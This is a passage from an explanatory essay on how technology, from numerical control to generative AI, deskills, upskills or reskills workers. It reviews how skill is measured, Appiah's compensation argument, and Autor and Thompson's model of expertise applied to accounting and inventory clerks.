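# Reskilling and upskilling as replies to deskilling: how technology shifts the mix of skills that people use at work

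## What do deskilling, upskilling and reskilling mean, and how is skill measured?

Deskilling is a loss of skill that follows a change in tools or in the way employers organise work. It can mean a fall in the skill a job requires or in the skill a person has. A common reply to worries about either is that people who stop using one skill make more use of others, or that workers and machines together do better than workers did before. This reply, the compensation argument, is much older than artificial intelligence (AI), but AI has revived it, and the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah is one of several people who have recently taken it up. Judging the argument requires being clear about what skill is, and the machinist's trade is a good place to start.

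Around 1950, a machinist in an American metalworking shop worked from an engineering drawing and made nearly every decision needed to produce the part, including which tool to use, how fast to turn the metal, how deep to cut and when to apply coolant. Basic training took about four years. Numerical control then introduced a control unit that read coded instructions from a tape and drove the machine tool. Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) describes how employers divided the trade around the new machines. A parts programmer worked out the steps at a desk, a clerk punched them onto tape for little more than half a machinist's pay, and an operator tended the machine while it cut. One company told a University of Michigan survey that training someone to make the same parts cost about twelve times as much by the old method as by the new. Braverman translated this as four years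 against four months, but the translation is rough because the figure is one firm's estimate and compares costs rather than training times.

When the first tape ran, the job at once demanded less skill, at least at the machine itself. The machinist who watched it could still cut metal by hand the next morning, so the machinist's own skill had not changed, though it might fade over the years without practice. Pay is a separate matter, because it depends on how many other people can do the work and how well those who do it can bargain. Green (2011) recounts in *What is Skill?* that British printers kept their skilled status and high wages long after electronic typesetting became available, and lost them only when the industry reorganised and moved.

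Green, a labour economist, attributes part of the confusion to differences between academic disciplines. Mainstream economists treat skill as a component of human capital, the present value of what a person can expect to earn, so they don't need to specify what the skill consists of. Sociologists call a job more skilled when its tasks are more complex. An economist and a sociologist could therefore agree on all the facts about a print works and still disagree about whether its printers were skilled.

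Upskilling is a rise in the skill that a person has or that a job requires, within the same line of work. Reskilling means learning different skills, usually for a different job. Some machinists reskilled. A government journal that Braverman cites reported that they often filled the new programming jobs. Braverman thought this was temporary, since graduates of two-year colleges could be hired for less. In the meantime, some former machine operators gained skill even though the operator's job now required less of it.

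A claim about deskilling needs a level as well as a meaning. It can be true of a person, a job, an occupation (all the jobs under one title) or an economy, and it may be true at one level but not at another. In *Deskilling, Upskilling, and Reskilling*, an essay on AI in knowledge work, Rafner, Dellermann and colleagues (2022) distinguish individual, organisational and societal deskilling. The organisational level is a useful addition because a firm can lose a skill that no worker has forgotten, for example when its machinists retire and it hires no replacements. Rafner and colleagues also compare four arrangements of people and AI, which a companion paper by Sherson, Rabecq and colleagues names human out of the loop, on the loop, in the loop, and "hybrid intelligence". Rafner and colleagues favour the last, in which designers treat the loss of expertise as a risk from the outset and build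 the system so that its users learn. Their case for it is an argument about design, and they say only that the benefits may follow in the long run.

In the EU-funded Digital Skills & Jobs Platform's *When GenAI changes the task, what happens to the worker?* (2026), the consultant Joseph Antoun calls the choice between deskilling and upskilling a false binary because both happen at once. This is right, but it leaves open whether both happen to the same people.

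### Braverman's thesis and the upgrading thesis

Braverman, who had been a coppersmith and a steelworker before becoming a publisher, took the machinist as one instance of a general rule. Part of the rule comes from the English mathematician Charles Babbage, who observed in 1832 that an employer who divides a craft into steps can buy exactly the skill each step needs, instead of paying one worker the rate for the hardest step all day. Babbage used wages in English pin-making to show that labour would have cost more than twice as much with all-round craftsmen in every position, even if they had worked as fast as the specialists.

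Braverman explained deskilling by control as well as cheapness, and on control he drew on Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management". As a foreman, Taylor had found that the machinists knew far more about the work than he did and could therefore set its pace. From 1880 he spent twenty-six years on metal-cutting experiments, running between 30,000 and 50,000 tests on twelve variables, and condensed the results into a slide rule that gave the best combination for each job. Machinists then had to follow instruction cards from the planning office instead of their own judgement, a change that numerical control later completed by machine. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution, and held that it was the basic tendency of work under capitalism, in offices as much as in factories.

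In Braverman's account, employers split up the process because the separate pieces cost less, not because the machine required it. Machinists already knew most of what a programmer needed to know, and he saw no practical obstacle to leaving the whole process in their hands.

Most academic writers of the time believed that technology was making work more skilled. John Bellamy Foster, in an introduction to the 1998 edition of Braverman, treats *Industrialism and Industrial Man* (1960) by Clark Kerr, John Dunlop and colleagues as the leading statement of this upgrading thesis, the view that new technology requires rising levels of skill and responsibility. The sociologist Robert Blauner argued in 1964 that workers' alienation had peaked with the assembly line and was declining as automation spread. Three clear trends supported the upgrading thesis: the share of labourers in the workforce had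 shrunk, the share of technical specialists had grown, and people stayed at school longer.

Braverman accepted that work as a whole involved more science than before, but denied that this helped the person at the machine. He compared those who spoke of a rising average to a statistician who reports being comfortable "with one foot in the fire and the other in ice water." He argued that the average hid the gap between engineers, who had gained knowledge, and operators, who had lost it. This is a good argument against relying on averages, but it does not prove that more people lost skill than gained it, and a close study of machine shops could not have proved that either.

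### Why the dispute stalled

By the 1980s there was a large literature on each side and little agreement. Spenner (1983), in *Deciphering Prometheus*, noticed that findings tended to depend on the research design. Studies of whole economies found little net change in skill, while case studies of industries found large changes in both directions. Spenner distinguished changes in the content of each job from changes in the number of people who hold it, which together determine the overall change in skill.

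In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, eighty are machinists, whose jobs need 48 months of training, and twenty are engineers, whose jobs need 60. The average job needs 50.4 months. A new machine reduces the machinist's job to 36 months, and firms come to employ forty machinists and sixty engineers. The average is still 50.4 months, because the change in the machinist's job lowered it by 9.6 months (0.8 × 12) and the shift of employment towards engineering raised it by the same amount (0.4 × 24). A researcher using national figures would correctly report no change in average skill, and one visiting the machine shops would correctly report that the machinist's job had lost a quarter of its skill. Neither finding shows whether the forty machinists whose jobs disappeared became engineers.

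Spenner also thought that skill had at least two dimensions: substantive complexity, meaning how demanding the work is, and autonomy-control, meaning how far workers direct it themselves. For the machinist, both declined together, which may be why Braverman felt little need to separate them. But Green points out that work under strict rules can still be complex, so a loss of discretion does not by itself show that the work has become less complex.

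Attewell (1987), in *The Deskilling Controversy*, criticised Braverman's position on theory, evidence and method, using the computerisation of clerical work as the main test. Attewell (1990), in *What is skill?*, attributed some of the deadlock to four rival schools that used the word "skill" for different things. Positivists treat skill as an attribute that an observer can measure. Ethnomethodologists, who study how people accomplish everyday activities, find great complexity in work that practice has made look effortless. Weberians, named after the sociologist Max Weber, study how occupations win the label "skilled" by restricting entry. Marxists ask whether workers plan the work they carry out. A typist might be highly skilled on the ethnomethodological view and unskilled on the Weberian one, and observing more typists would not settle the disagreement.

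Vallas (1990), in *The Concept of Skill*, thought that theorists had dismissed deskilling too quickly, since the findings were still inconclusive. Vallas conceded that case studies could not measure shifts in employment between occupations, but thought they still had an important use. That seems fair, because an average across occupations would not have shown what happened to machinists.

### What each measure misses

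Occupational titles offer the longest record of skill, because censuses have collected them for generations. Statisticians rank the titles by skill and count the workers under each. Braverman criticised this practice. In the 1930s Alba Edwards of the US Census Bureau divided manual workers outside the crafts into operatives, who worked with machines, and labourers, who did not. Officials came to call the operatives "semi-skilled". This made a truck driver semi-skilled and the driver of a team of horses unskilled, although managing horses is surely no easier to learn. As trucks replaced horses, the statistics showed a more skilled workforce. Farm hands, many of whom had mastered a broad craft, fell from 17.7 per cent of American workers in 1900 to 1.7 per cent in 1970, and the statistics counted this decline as a rise in skill too.

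Job titles can also make an occupation appear to lose skill when the harder work has only moved to a neighbouring title and the work itself has stayed the same. *The upgrading and downgrading of occupations*, an article critical of the deskilling thesis, faults the thesis's case studies for ignoring the variety within occupations and possible shifts in the boundaries between neighbouring ones.

Years of schooling can rise without jobs demanding more skill. The median for employed American civilians rose from 10.6 years in 1948 to 12.4 by the end of the 1960s. Braverman attributed much of the rise to causes outside the workplace, such as laws that kept the young out of the labour market and public subsidies for veterans' education. Employers then began to ask for diplomas because so many applicants had them. Handel (2020) notes in *Job Skill Requirements* that the schooling of American taxi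 drivers rose in step with everyone else's, though the job was changing slowly. Job advertisements can also overstate the education a job requires. In one large database, 65 per cent of online postings for administrative assistants asked for a university degree, when 19 per cent of working administrative assistants had one.

Wages are easy to obtain but hard to interpret as a measure of skill. Handel imagines factory workers whose union wins them a middling wage. If the union collapses and pay falls, a researcher who ranks jobs by pay will record a loss of middle-skill jobs, even though the workers are still doing the same tasks. Pay can also reflect bias. Green describes how employers and the public regard some jobs held mostly by women as unskilled, accept low pay for them for that reason, and then take the low pay as evidence that the jobs are unskilled.

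A more direct approach is to rate what the job involves. For the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* (DOT), the US Department of Labor sent trained analysts to workplaces to score each occupation on its dealings with data, people and things. Visits were expensive, and the department updated the 1977 ratings only once, in part, in 1991, so the scores largely describe work between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s. Researchers could use them to track employment moving between occupations, but could learn almost nothing about changes within an occupation. This seriously limits their use for testing Braverman's thesis, which was chiefly about changes within occupations.

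O*NET, which replaced the DOT after 2000, relies heavily on surveys of workers. It covers far more topics than the DOT did, but many of its questions are vague. One asks what level of "estimating" a job needs on a scale from 1 to 7, with crating household furniture as an example near the bottom and judging the natural resources beneath the oceans near the top. Handel objects that nobody can say how a job at level 3 differs from one at level 4, except by the number. O*NET's designers also intended it to help people find suitable work, not to track change.

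Asking workers general questions is no better. When the research organisation RAND asked Americans in 2015 whether their job involved complex tasks, 70 per cent said yes, but each was free to decide what "complex" meant. Handel's own survey uses factual questions where possible, such as how often or for how long a worker does something. Studying change within jobs also requires repeating the same questions over time. Britain and Germany have repeated surveys of job requirements over decades, but the United States has not.

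All these measures describe the job, or stand in for it. Finding out what a person can do requires a test, and when a machine helps with the work, it matters whether the person can use it during the test. Aided performance is how well people do with the tool, and unaided performance is how well they do without it. A novice with a good tool may match an expert without having learned anything. In *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems*, Crowston and Bolici review AI applications and report that deskilling, or a levelling of ability between people, is a common outcome, though some systems call for new skills. An unaided test can show whether people's abilities have levelled or only their output, but not whether anyone still needs the ability. For example, a machinist who has forgotten how to set a lathe by hand may still run a tape-controlled one well.

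Researchers have seldom been able to compare workers' abilities with what their jobs demand. Handel (2005) reviewed the American evidence and found limited reliable data on abilities, even less on job demands, and no common scale for comparing them. The OECD's survey of adult skills has since narrowed the gap by combining literacy tests with questions about job requirements, but a literacy test will not detect a decline in craft skills. Employers could collect better evidence themselves. Jacob Sherson and Janet Rafner, two of the researchers behind the hybrid intelligence proposal, told Communications of the ACM that organisations should track human capacity as well as technical capacity.

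### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists now usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks, which are units of work that produce output. A skill is a capability that a person uses to perform tasks. A machinist's tasks included reading the drawing, choosing the cut, guiding the tool and checking the part. Numerical control automated the guiding of the tool and moved the choice of cut to an office, leaving fewer tasks for the machinist at the machine.

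A task is routine if somebody can write it down as explicit rules, so that conventional software or machinery can do it. A routine task in this sense need not be dull or easy. Choosing the speed and depth of a cut took a machinist years to learn, and it became routine only after Taylor had cut up more than 800,000 pounds of iron and steel to find the rules. Removing a routine task can lower or raise the skill needed for the rest of the job, depending on whether the task was among the job's harder or easier parts. This is the starting point of the economic model of expertise.

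## How might the loss of one skill be made good?

People who argue that the loss of one skill can be made good may mean that workers turn to other skills, that specialists keep up a skill everyone else has dropped, or that machines improve the work. For example, accountants turned to other skills when VisiCalc and other spreadsheet programs took over adding columns, which left more time for tax strategy. The first claim is about what one person can do, the second is about what a community can do, and the third is about how good the output is, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

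Appiah's *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, which The Atlantic published in October 2025 as "The Age of De-Skilling", gives the fullest recent statement of the argument and draws on all three versions. He starts with Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who refused the gift of writing because people would stop exercising their memories. Appiah grants that the king had a point, since bards once memorized whole epics and writing made this unnecessary. But writing also made legal commentary, reliable history and science possible. Sailors likewise stopped reading the stars closely when they got sextants, and gave up sextants when they got satellites. Each time, Appiah writes, "individual virtuosity waned, but overall performance advanced."

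Appiah illustrates the role of specialists with the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who could not tell an elm from a beech but could still talk about elms because botanists and foresters knew the difference. Similarly, no one can make a pencil alone, because it takes the skills of foresters, saw millers, miners, chemists and lacquerers. Appiah concludes that human capability lies in networks of people, and that the important comparison for AI is between people who use it and people who don't.

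Writing is strong evidence that a society can make good the loss of a skill, but weak evidence that an individual can. Most of its benefits went to people born long afterwards, and they did not help a bard whose audience had learned to read. The elm and pencil examples do not involve a lost skill, since Putnam had not lost the ability to identify elms and no single person ever had all the skills that go into a modern pencil. They show that people can rely on skills they lack, but not that a community will keep a skill its members are giving up. That requires someone to keep training new specialists and someone to pay for it.

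### Tools as part of the mind

Appiah remarks that human thought has always spilled over into instruments, symbols and other people. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) makes the stronger claim that a tool can be part of its user's mind. One of its examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Mentally rotating a shape through 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while choosing and pressing a button to rotate it on the screen takes about 300. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers saw no good reason to count the mental rotation as thought but not the button-pressing.

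In Clark and Chalmers's best-known example, an imaginary man named Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to know in a notebook he carries everywhere. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, much as Inga, whose memory is healthy, recalls it. They argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it.

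If Clark and Chalmers are right, the argument that tools can compensate for lost skills becomes much stronger, because a person who has moved an ability into a reliable tool still has it. In their example, Otto relies on a notebook the way Inga relies on her memory, so testing him without it would be like testing her with part of her brain removed. Unaided tests would then be a weaker measure of what people can do, although Clark and Chalmers accept that abilities a person can carry anywhere are of interest in their own right.

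Not every tool counts as part of its user's mind in the sense Clark and Chalmers proposed in 1998. Otto's notebook does because he consults it constantly, can get at it easily and accepts what he finds there without checking. He also endorsed each entry when he wrote it, though Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether this is necessary. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that language models tend to express high confidence whether or not they are right, so a careful user does not accept their answers without checking. They conclude that such a user is consulting the model, and that the model is not part of the user's mind in Clark and Chalmers's sense.

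Clark still favours thinking with machines, and in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) he describes the building of hybrid thinking systems as part of human nature. But Frankel's *AI may blunt our thinking skills* (2025) reports that he advises users to treat a chatbot like a colleague who sometimes has great ideas and sometimes goes completely off the rails. Sensible people check what such a colleague tells them, and checking usually takes some knowledge of the subject. So even if the theory shows that Otto can do without a good memory, it does not follow that a chatbot's user can do without knowledge.

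Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, go further than Clark and Chalmers in treating AI as part of the self, yet they think it differs from earlier tools. Writing and calculators took over particular functions such as storage and arithmetic, whereas generative AI also weighs evidence and recommends what to do. They see the danger in "unstructured delegation" rather than in deskilling itself. By this they mean handing over evaluation without setting boundaries, such as a requirement that the system justify its answers and signal uncertainty.

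### The argument premise by premise

The strongest conclusion that anyone could draw from the compensation argument is that nobody ends up worse off. It needs five premises:

1. People redeploy the effort that the tool frees.
2. The skill they gain is worth at least as much as the skill they lose.
3. They can acquire the new skill without having the old one.
4. The people who lose the skill share in the gain.
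5. The tool or the specialist will be there when needed.

Someone who claims only that output will improve has to show that the tool will keep working, but not that anybody learned anything.

**Redeployed effort.** Accountants seem to have used their freed time well, although Appiah gives no figures. Melumad and Yun (2025) found a counterexample when they asked 1,100 volunteers to research how to plant a vegetable garden, using either a web search or ChatGPT, and then write advice about it. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ChatGPT users spent less time learning, learned less and gave advice that raters found less helpful. They did not spend the time they saved on learning more about the subject, though they may have used it for something better after the experiment. Clark told Frankel that "offloading begets offloading", a spiral in which people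 who hand over mental work use their minds less and then hand over more.

Huseynova interviewed eight practitioners and researchers for *Addressing Deskilling as a Result of Human-AI Augmentation in the Workplace*. Most of them thought that losing skills in manual labour and data entry would free people for more meaningful work. One, an AI strategist at a Canadian bank, expected people to hone their analytical skills as summarising lost its value, but called the general idea "the futurist's dream" and did not know whether it would happen. Time diaries could help settle the question if workers kept them before and after a tool arrived, and a similar group without the tool kept them over the same period. The diaries would have to record what people did as well as for how long, because extra time spent on easy work would not give them practice at harder work.

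**Equal worth.** Writing is an easy case for the argument, since few people would trade law, history and science for the ability to recite epics. A Boston bakery studied by the sociologist Richard Sennett is harder. As Appiah retells it, the bakers of the 1970s were Greek men who took pride in judging by smell and sight when the bread was ready. By the 1990s their successors were tapping icons on a touch screen. One joked that she had the skills for baking, shoemaking or printing, meaning that she didn't really need any.

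Researchers could compare how long the old and new skills take to learn, how much each pays, and which one people would keep if they had both. Even if all three measures gave the same result, researchers could not determine how much extra pay makes up for the loss of a craft.

Calculators offer the best evidence that people can learn a harder skill without doing all the easier work by hand. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews by Hembree and Dessart (1986) and Ellington (2003), covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. In those mathematics lessons, however, teachers could decide when students used calculators. Cash and colleagues report that school students who could get a chatbot to solve their practice problems later did worse on their own than students who had never had it.

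Supervising a machine may depend on the old skill even more than learning does. Appiah describes an experiment in which people were better than a machine at telling apart similar wrens and woodpeckers, but worse at spotting fake hotel reviews. When people saw the machine's suggestions, they sorted birds better than either had alone. On hotel reviews, they overruled the machine too often and made the results worse. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Margondai and colleagues, found a similar pattern when they pooled 106 experiments. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat the better of the two when that was the person, but did worse when it was the AI.

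Most of those experiments used simpler systems than today's, and their results varied widely. But if the pattern holds, then as AI improves, there will be more tasks in which a person's contribution makes the result worse. The tool version of the argument would then support leaving the person out, which may be good for output but hardly compensates the person for the lost skill. A direct test would be to train one group in the old skill before giving them the tool, give another group the tool from the start, and compare how many planted errors each group catches.

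People are most likely to gain from losing a skill when they chose to give it up. A neuroscientist whom Appiah knows drafts grant proposals with a language model and doesn't mind if the ability to write them fades, because the time saved goes into research. Employees have less say over who benefits from the time they save. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) examined payroll-linked data on 25,000 workers in 7,000 Danish workplaces. According to Margondai and colleagues, two years after chatbots arrived the workers were saving modest amounts of time, but the study found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of eleven exposed occupations. Payroll data cannot show whether these workers lost any skill, but the results suggest that saving time at work does not by itself raise pay.

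At the Boston bakery, easier work opened the jobs to women and to people of many backgrounds, and labour became cheaper. Appiah reasonably counts the wider access as a benefit, but a newcomer's job does not compensate the baker whose craft it replaced. Testing whether workers recover from losing a skill means following the same people for years after the skill loses its value, because an occupation's average wage includes newcomers and leaves out people who have left.

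Putnam could safely leave identifying elms to others because foresters were readily available and a mistake would have done him little harm. Relying on a shopping list is less safe because it can be left at home. The psychologist Lauren Richmond told Frankel that shoppers who forget their list are worse off than if they had planned to remember the items, because writing something down leads people to delete it mentally.

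A tool can also be available but contain wrong information. Clark and Chalmers wondered whether Otto would believe an entry that somebody else had slipped into his notebook. In 2019, researchers at the University of Waterloo tested something similar. They let volunteers type a list of words, then secretly added one. Frankel reports that the volunteers were highly confident that the extra word had been there all along.

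Clark and Chalmers fairly answer worries about availability by pointing out that brains also fail, during sleep or drunkenness for example, and that a tool need only be there most of the time. But when a satellite network or online service fails, all its users lose it at once, whereas people do not all fall asleep at the same time. Clark now worries about power cuts and cyberattacks for this reason, and the US Naval Academy teaches basic celestial navigation again in case of GPS jamming. Organisations could test the premise by withdrawing a tool without notice in a safe setting, and by counting how many specialists they are training as well as how many they have.

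### Capacities with no substitute

Someone could accept all five premises for ordinary skills and still hold that certain capacities have no substitute. Appiah, who is generally hopeful, makes two exceptions. One is "erosive" de-skilling, in which people slowly lose basic mental or perceptual capacities by relying too much on tools, and gain nothing in return. By definition, the term covers only cases where compensation has failed, and it does not show how common they are.

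His other exception, "constitutive" de-skilling, is a deeper objection because it is the loss of capacities such as judgement, imagination and empathy, which Appiah regards as part of what makes people human. He fears shallower conversation, less patience with ambiguity, and stock phrases where people would once have searched for the right word, rather than spectacular failures. In his view, faster work could not make up for this loss, because it would change who people are.

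General mental abilities, such as working memory, may be safer than particular skills. Cash and colleagues note that training people on mental tasks makes them better at those tasks but rarely improves general abilities, and they infer that handing tasks to AI may do these abilities little harm. The inference is shaky, because an ability that practice cannot raise might still decline without use. Cash and colleagues also mention that schooling is associated with modest changes in basic abilities, and that nobody yet knows how years of relying on AI will affect people, especially those who start as young children. A person could also keep an excellent working memory but lose the habit of judging things independently.

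The philosopher Shannon Vallor has extended the idea of deskilling from crafts to ethics. Vallor argues that people need practice to notice what is morally at stake and to act well, and that technology can take away chances to practise, for instance when people defer to an algorithm's judgement. This mechanism is plausible, but researchers have barely tested it. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found mostly conceptual work on moral deskilling, and mentions only one quasi-experimental classroom study, with a modest effect.

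Vallor has also questioned the historical basis of the compensation argument. In the past automation eventually created what Vallor calls "new and enriched domains", but *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017) warns that present technical, political and economic conditions may disrupt that pattern. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) draws on Vallor's work to suggest, more hopefully, that if people attend to virtue and judgement, the loss of technical skills might turn into reskilling in humanistic ones. But the paper adds that decision-makers have good reason to delegate first whichever task frees the most judgement, and if that is always the same task, they will never practise the skill it needs.

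*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026) proposes a rule for deciding which skills people should not hand over. Under this rule, using a robot vacuum cleaner or a pocket calculator is acceptable, but relying on a language model to choose whom to date or to write one's first academic essay is not. On this view, the skills to keep are those that make up individual or collective autonomy. They include the general capacity to make informed decisions over a lifetime, the skills that democratic decision-making needs, and capacities that AI cannot simulate, such as moral cognition. AI's inability to simulate a capacity is a weak reason for protecting it, because that reason would disappear if AI learned to simulate it.

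The four arguments for the proposal concern unhealthy dependence, an electromagnetic pulse, the value of autonomy and the right to an open future (roughly, a young person's right not to have later choices closed off). An electromagnetic pulse could disable electronics over a wide area, which is a good reason for some people to keep practical skills such as navigating by hand, but a poor reason for everyone to choose their own dates. The arguments from autonomy and an open future would apply even if the machines never failed.

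### Losses that nobody regrets

Appiah argues that most deskilling turns out to be benign in the long run. Telegraph operators' fluency in dots and dashes disappeared along with the telegraph lines, and few people miss scrubbing laundry by hand or doing long division on paper. The evidence on older technology is also fairly reassuring. Margondai and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Benge and Scullin (2025) of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used everyday technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This is only an association, and it may arise partly because people whose minds are already failing give up their devices.

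The fact that nobody misses a skill is weaker evidence than it seems that its loss did no harm. Most people alive today never learned Morse code, so they can't miss it, and most of the operators who might have missed it are dead. Generative AI may also differ from earlier tools. Margondai and colleagues observe that earlier tools stored information and did arithmetic while people still composed the thoughts, whereas a language model can compose them too. They call this a hypothesis with early and limited support.

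More evidence would settle some of these disagreements, such as whether freed time goes into practice, whether basic abilities decline and whether a tool's users can cope without it. But evidence alone cannot settle whether a skill is worth having for its own sake. Before the gramophone, middle-class families in nineteenth-century Europe who wanted to hear a symphony at home usually had to play it themselves, in an arrangement for two players at one piano. Afterwards they could hear far more music but had less reason to learn to play it. People who agree on these facts could still disagree about whether the gain was worth the loss.

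Some disputes mix the two kinds of question. Appiah recalls that when the physicist Victor Weisskopf was handed printouts of computer simulations, he told his colleagues that the computer understood the answer but he didn't think they did. If understanding matters because it helps physicists catch mistakes, an experiment could show how much they lose by relying on the computer. But the computer's accuracy is irrelevant if the purpose of physics is to understand.

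## Why does automation raise the skill required in some occupations and lower it in others?

In 1980, the work of accounting clerks and inventory clerks seemed equally suited to computerisation. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, and inventory clerks checked stock and worked out prices. Much of this was routine, and computers took over a good deal of it in both occupations, but by 2018 the two had moved in opposite directions.

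| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

These figures come from *Expertise* (2025), by the economists Autor and Thompson. Average American pay rose by about a quarter over the same period, so relative to the average worker, accounting clerks' pay rose by roughly a tenth and inventory clerks' pay fell by roughly 30 per cent.

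Automation raised the skill required of accounting clerks because it removed their easier tasks, and lowered the skill required of inventory clerks because it removed their harder ones. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes how accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, leaving the clerks with difficult reconciliations and other problems. Scanners and inventory systems took over tracking and pricing, which had been the hardest part of an inventory clerk's job, and left mostly counting and stocking. Existing theories had trouble explaining this difference. If employers pay the same price for the same skill everywhere, a fall in demand for routine skills should hurt both kinds of clerk. Economists who measure exposure, or how many of an occupation's tasks a machine could do, would also expect the two to fare alike.

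### A model of expertise

Expertise here means the ability to do tasks that not every worker can do. In the lecture *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?*, Autor and Thompson (2024) compared crossing guards, whose median pay in the United States is $36,370 a year, with air traffic controllers, whose median is $137,380. Both prevent collisions, but far more people could start work immediately as crossing guards.

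Autor and Thompson's model ranks tasks and workers on a single scale of expertise. A worker with expertise e can do a task rated t only if e is at least t, so a more expert worker can always replace a less expert one, but not the reverse. Generic tasks, such as greeting customers or boxing light goods, fall below this scale, and anybody can do them.

Each worker must do every task in an occupation that a machine does not. Professional workers, for instance, file their own travel claims because only the traveller knows what each receipt was for. The hardest remaining task sets the skill required to enter the occupation. When a machine takes over that task, workers no longer need the expertise for it, and the requirement falls to the level of the next hardest task.

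The formal version labels each occupation by the rating of its hardest task, φ, which lies between 0 and 1. The occupation contains an amount φ of expert tasks and an amount θ(1 − φ) of generic ones, where θ is a constant greater than 1. Machines start at the bottom of the ladder and can do every expert task rated up to I, the state of automation. The share of the occupation's income that goes to the owners of machines is then

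α(φ) = min(φ, I) / (φ + θ(1 − φ)).

The capital share is the fraction of the occupation's tasks that machines perform. The numerator is the work machines do, which is everything up to I, or all the expert tasks if I has already passed φ. The denominator is all the work in the occupation.

Suppose θ is 1.5 and machines can do tasks rated up to 0.4. An occupation with φ = 0.8 has 0.8 units of expert tasks and 0.3 units of generic ones, so machines do 0.4 out of 1.1 units, or 36 per cent. An occupation with φ = 0.2 has 0.2 units of expert tasks and 1.2 units of generic ones, so machines do 0.2 out of 1.4 units, or 14 per cent. The second occupation is much less automated, but only its workers have lost their protection from competition, because machines now do all of its expert tasks and anyone can do the rest. A count of exposed tasks can therefore be a poor guide to which workers lose from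 automation.

Workers in the first occupation spread the time they save over the remaining tasks, so they become more productive and earn more. This reuse of saved time is an assumption of the model, and it is also the first premise of the compensation argument. Their pay keeps rising until machines reach 0.8, then drops at once to the wage that anybody can earn. Employment jumps as newcomers enter the occupation, then declines slowly as machines open up other occupations where the work is more productive.

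Autor and Thompson prove that in this model automation always raises total output but also always makes some people worse off, even though the model assumes that everyone finds work. The newcomers gain, and experts lose when their last scarce task is automated.

### The entry bar and the average

A small example shows how the idea works and where it is weak. Suppose a job has four tasks, rated 1, 2, 3 and 6 for skill. The average is 3, and the entry bar, set by the hardest task, is 6. If a machine takes over the task rated 6, the average falls to 2 and the bar falls to 3, so many more people can do the job. If it takes over the task rated 1 instead, the average rises to 3.67 but the bar stays at 6, so the same people qualify as before.

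Autor and Thompson's formal model concerns the minimum skill needed to enter an occupation, but their evidence measures the average skill its tasks require, as they note in a footnote. They argue that rising requirements shrank the pool of people able to work as accounting clerks. In the formal model, removing easy tasks cannot shrink that pool. It makes workers more productive, which raises their pay, but leaves their number unchanged. Employment falls only relative to occupations that have become easier to enter, whereas the number of accounting clerks fell by half a million.

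Two things could close the gap. Someone who can just about manage the hardest task for a quarter of the day may not manage it for a third. Employers may also add harder tasks as they automate easy ones, and adding a task rated 7 would raise both the average and the bar. Both explanations are plausible, but the formal model includes neither.

The order in which machines take tasks also matters. In the formal model, machines take the easiest tasks first, though Autor and Thompson note that its general structure allows any order. Amazon's warehouses may be a case where automation first lowers the skill an occupation requires and later raises it, though the rise is still a forecast. Inventory software removed much of the thinking from warehouse jobs, and an undercover worker complained in 2013 that the staff had become machines. The company now plans to replace more than half a million of these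 jobs with robots. Autor and Thompson suggest that the remaining work could be more technical, better paid and scarcer.

In a model that Graetz helped to develop, how hard a task is to automate is separate from how much training a person needs to do it. If two tasks are equally hard to automate, a firm automates the one that takes people longer to learn, because that labour costs more.

Employers can also change which tasks make up a job. Even without a machine, an employer can lower the skill needed to enter the job by giving the task rated 6 to a specialist, as Babbage's pin-makers did. Autor and Thompson do not model why tasks belong together, but *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) includes the employer's choice in its theory, so a job's skill requirement depends on how the employer divides the work as well as on what AI does.

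The same task can be relatively easy in one occupation and relatively hard in another. Proofreading, for example, is one of a professor's easier tasks but one of an editorial assistant's harder ones. Software that proofreads well would therefore raise the average expertise of the professor's remaining work and lower that of the assistant's.

### Testing the model on 303 occupations

Autor and Thompson used the written task descriptions in the 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* and the 2018 edition of O*NET instead of official skill ratings. Because the two sources seldom describe a task in the same words, the researchers used software from OpenAI to place each description in a space of 1,536 dimensions, where descriptions with similar meanings lie close together. They counted a 1977 task as removed if it had no close match in 2018, and a 2018 task as added if it had no close match in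 1977. They chose the cut-off for a close match after checking 600 proposed matches by hand.

The researchers measured expertise by the jargon in descriptions of work. People who often discuss a specialised thing tend to coin a word for it, so a description that needs specialist words probably describes specialist work. A word scores highly if it is both uncommon and confined to a few fields. "Pernicious" is rare but appears in writing about many subjects, so it scores lower than "elasticity", which usually appears in writing about economics. The researchers took word frequencies from a guide to the texts that American pupils and students read, then averaged the scores over each task and each occupation.

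The scores track pay. Occupations one standard deviation higher in expertise paid 16 log points more in 1980 and 31 more in 2018 (a log point is close to 1 per cent when differences are small). *Beyond Job Displacement* reports these as the differences left after controlling for education and broad type of occupation, but in the journal article they are the raw differences. With the fullest controls they shrink to 7 and 12 log points, though the association is still clear.

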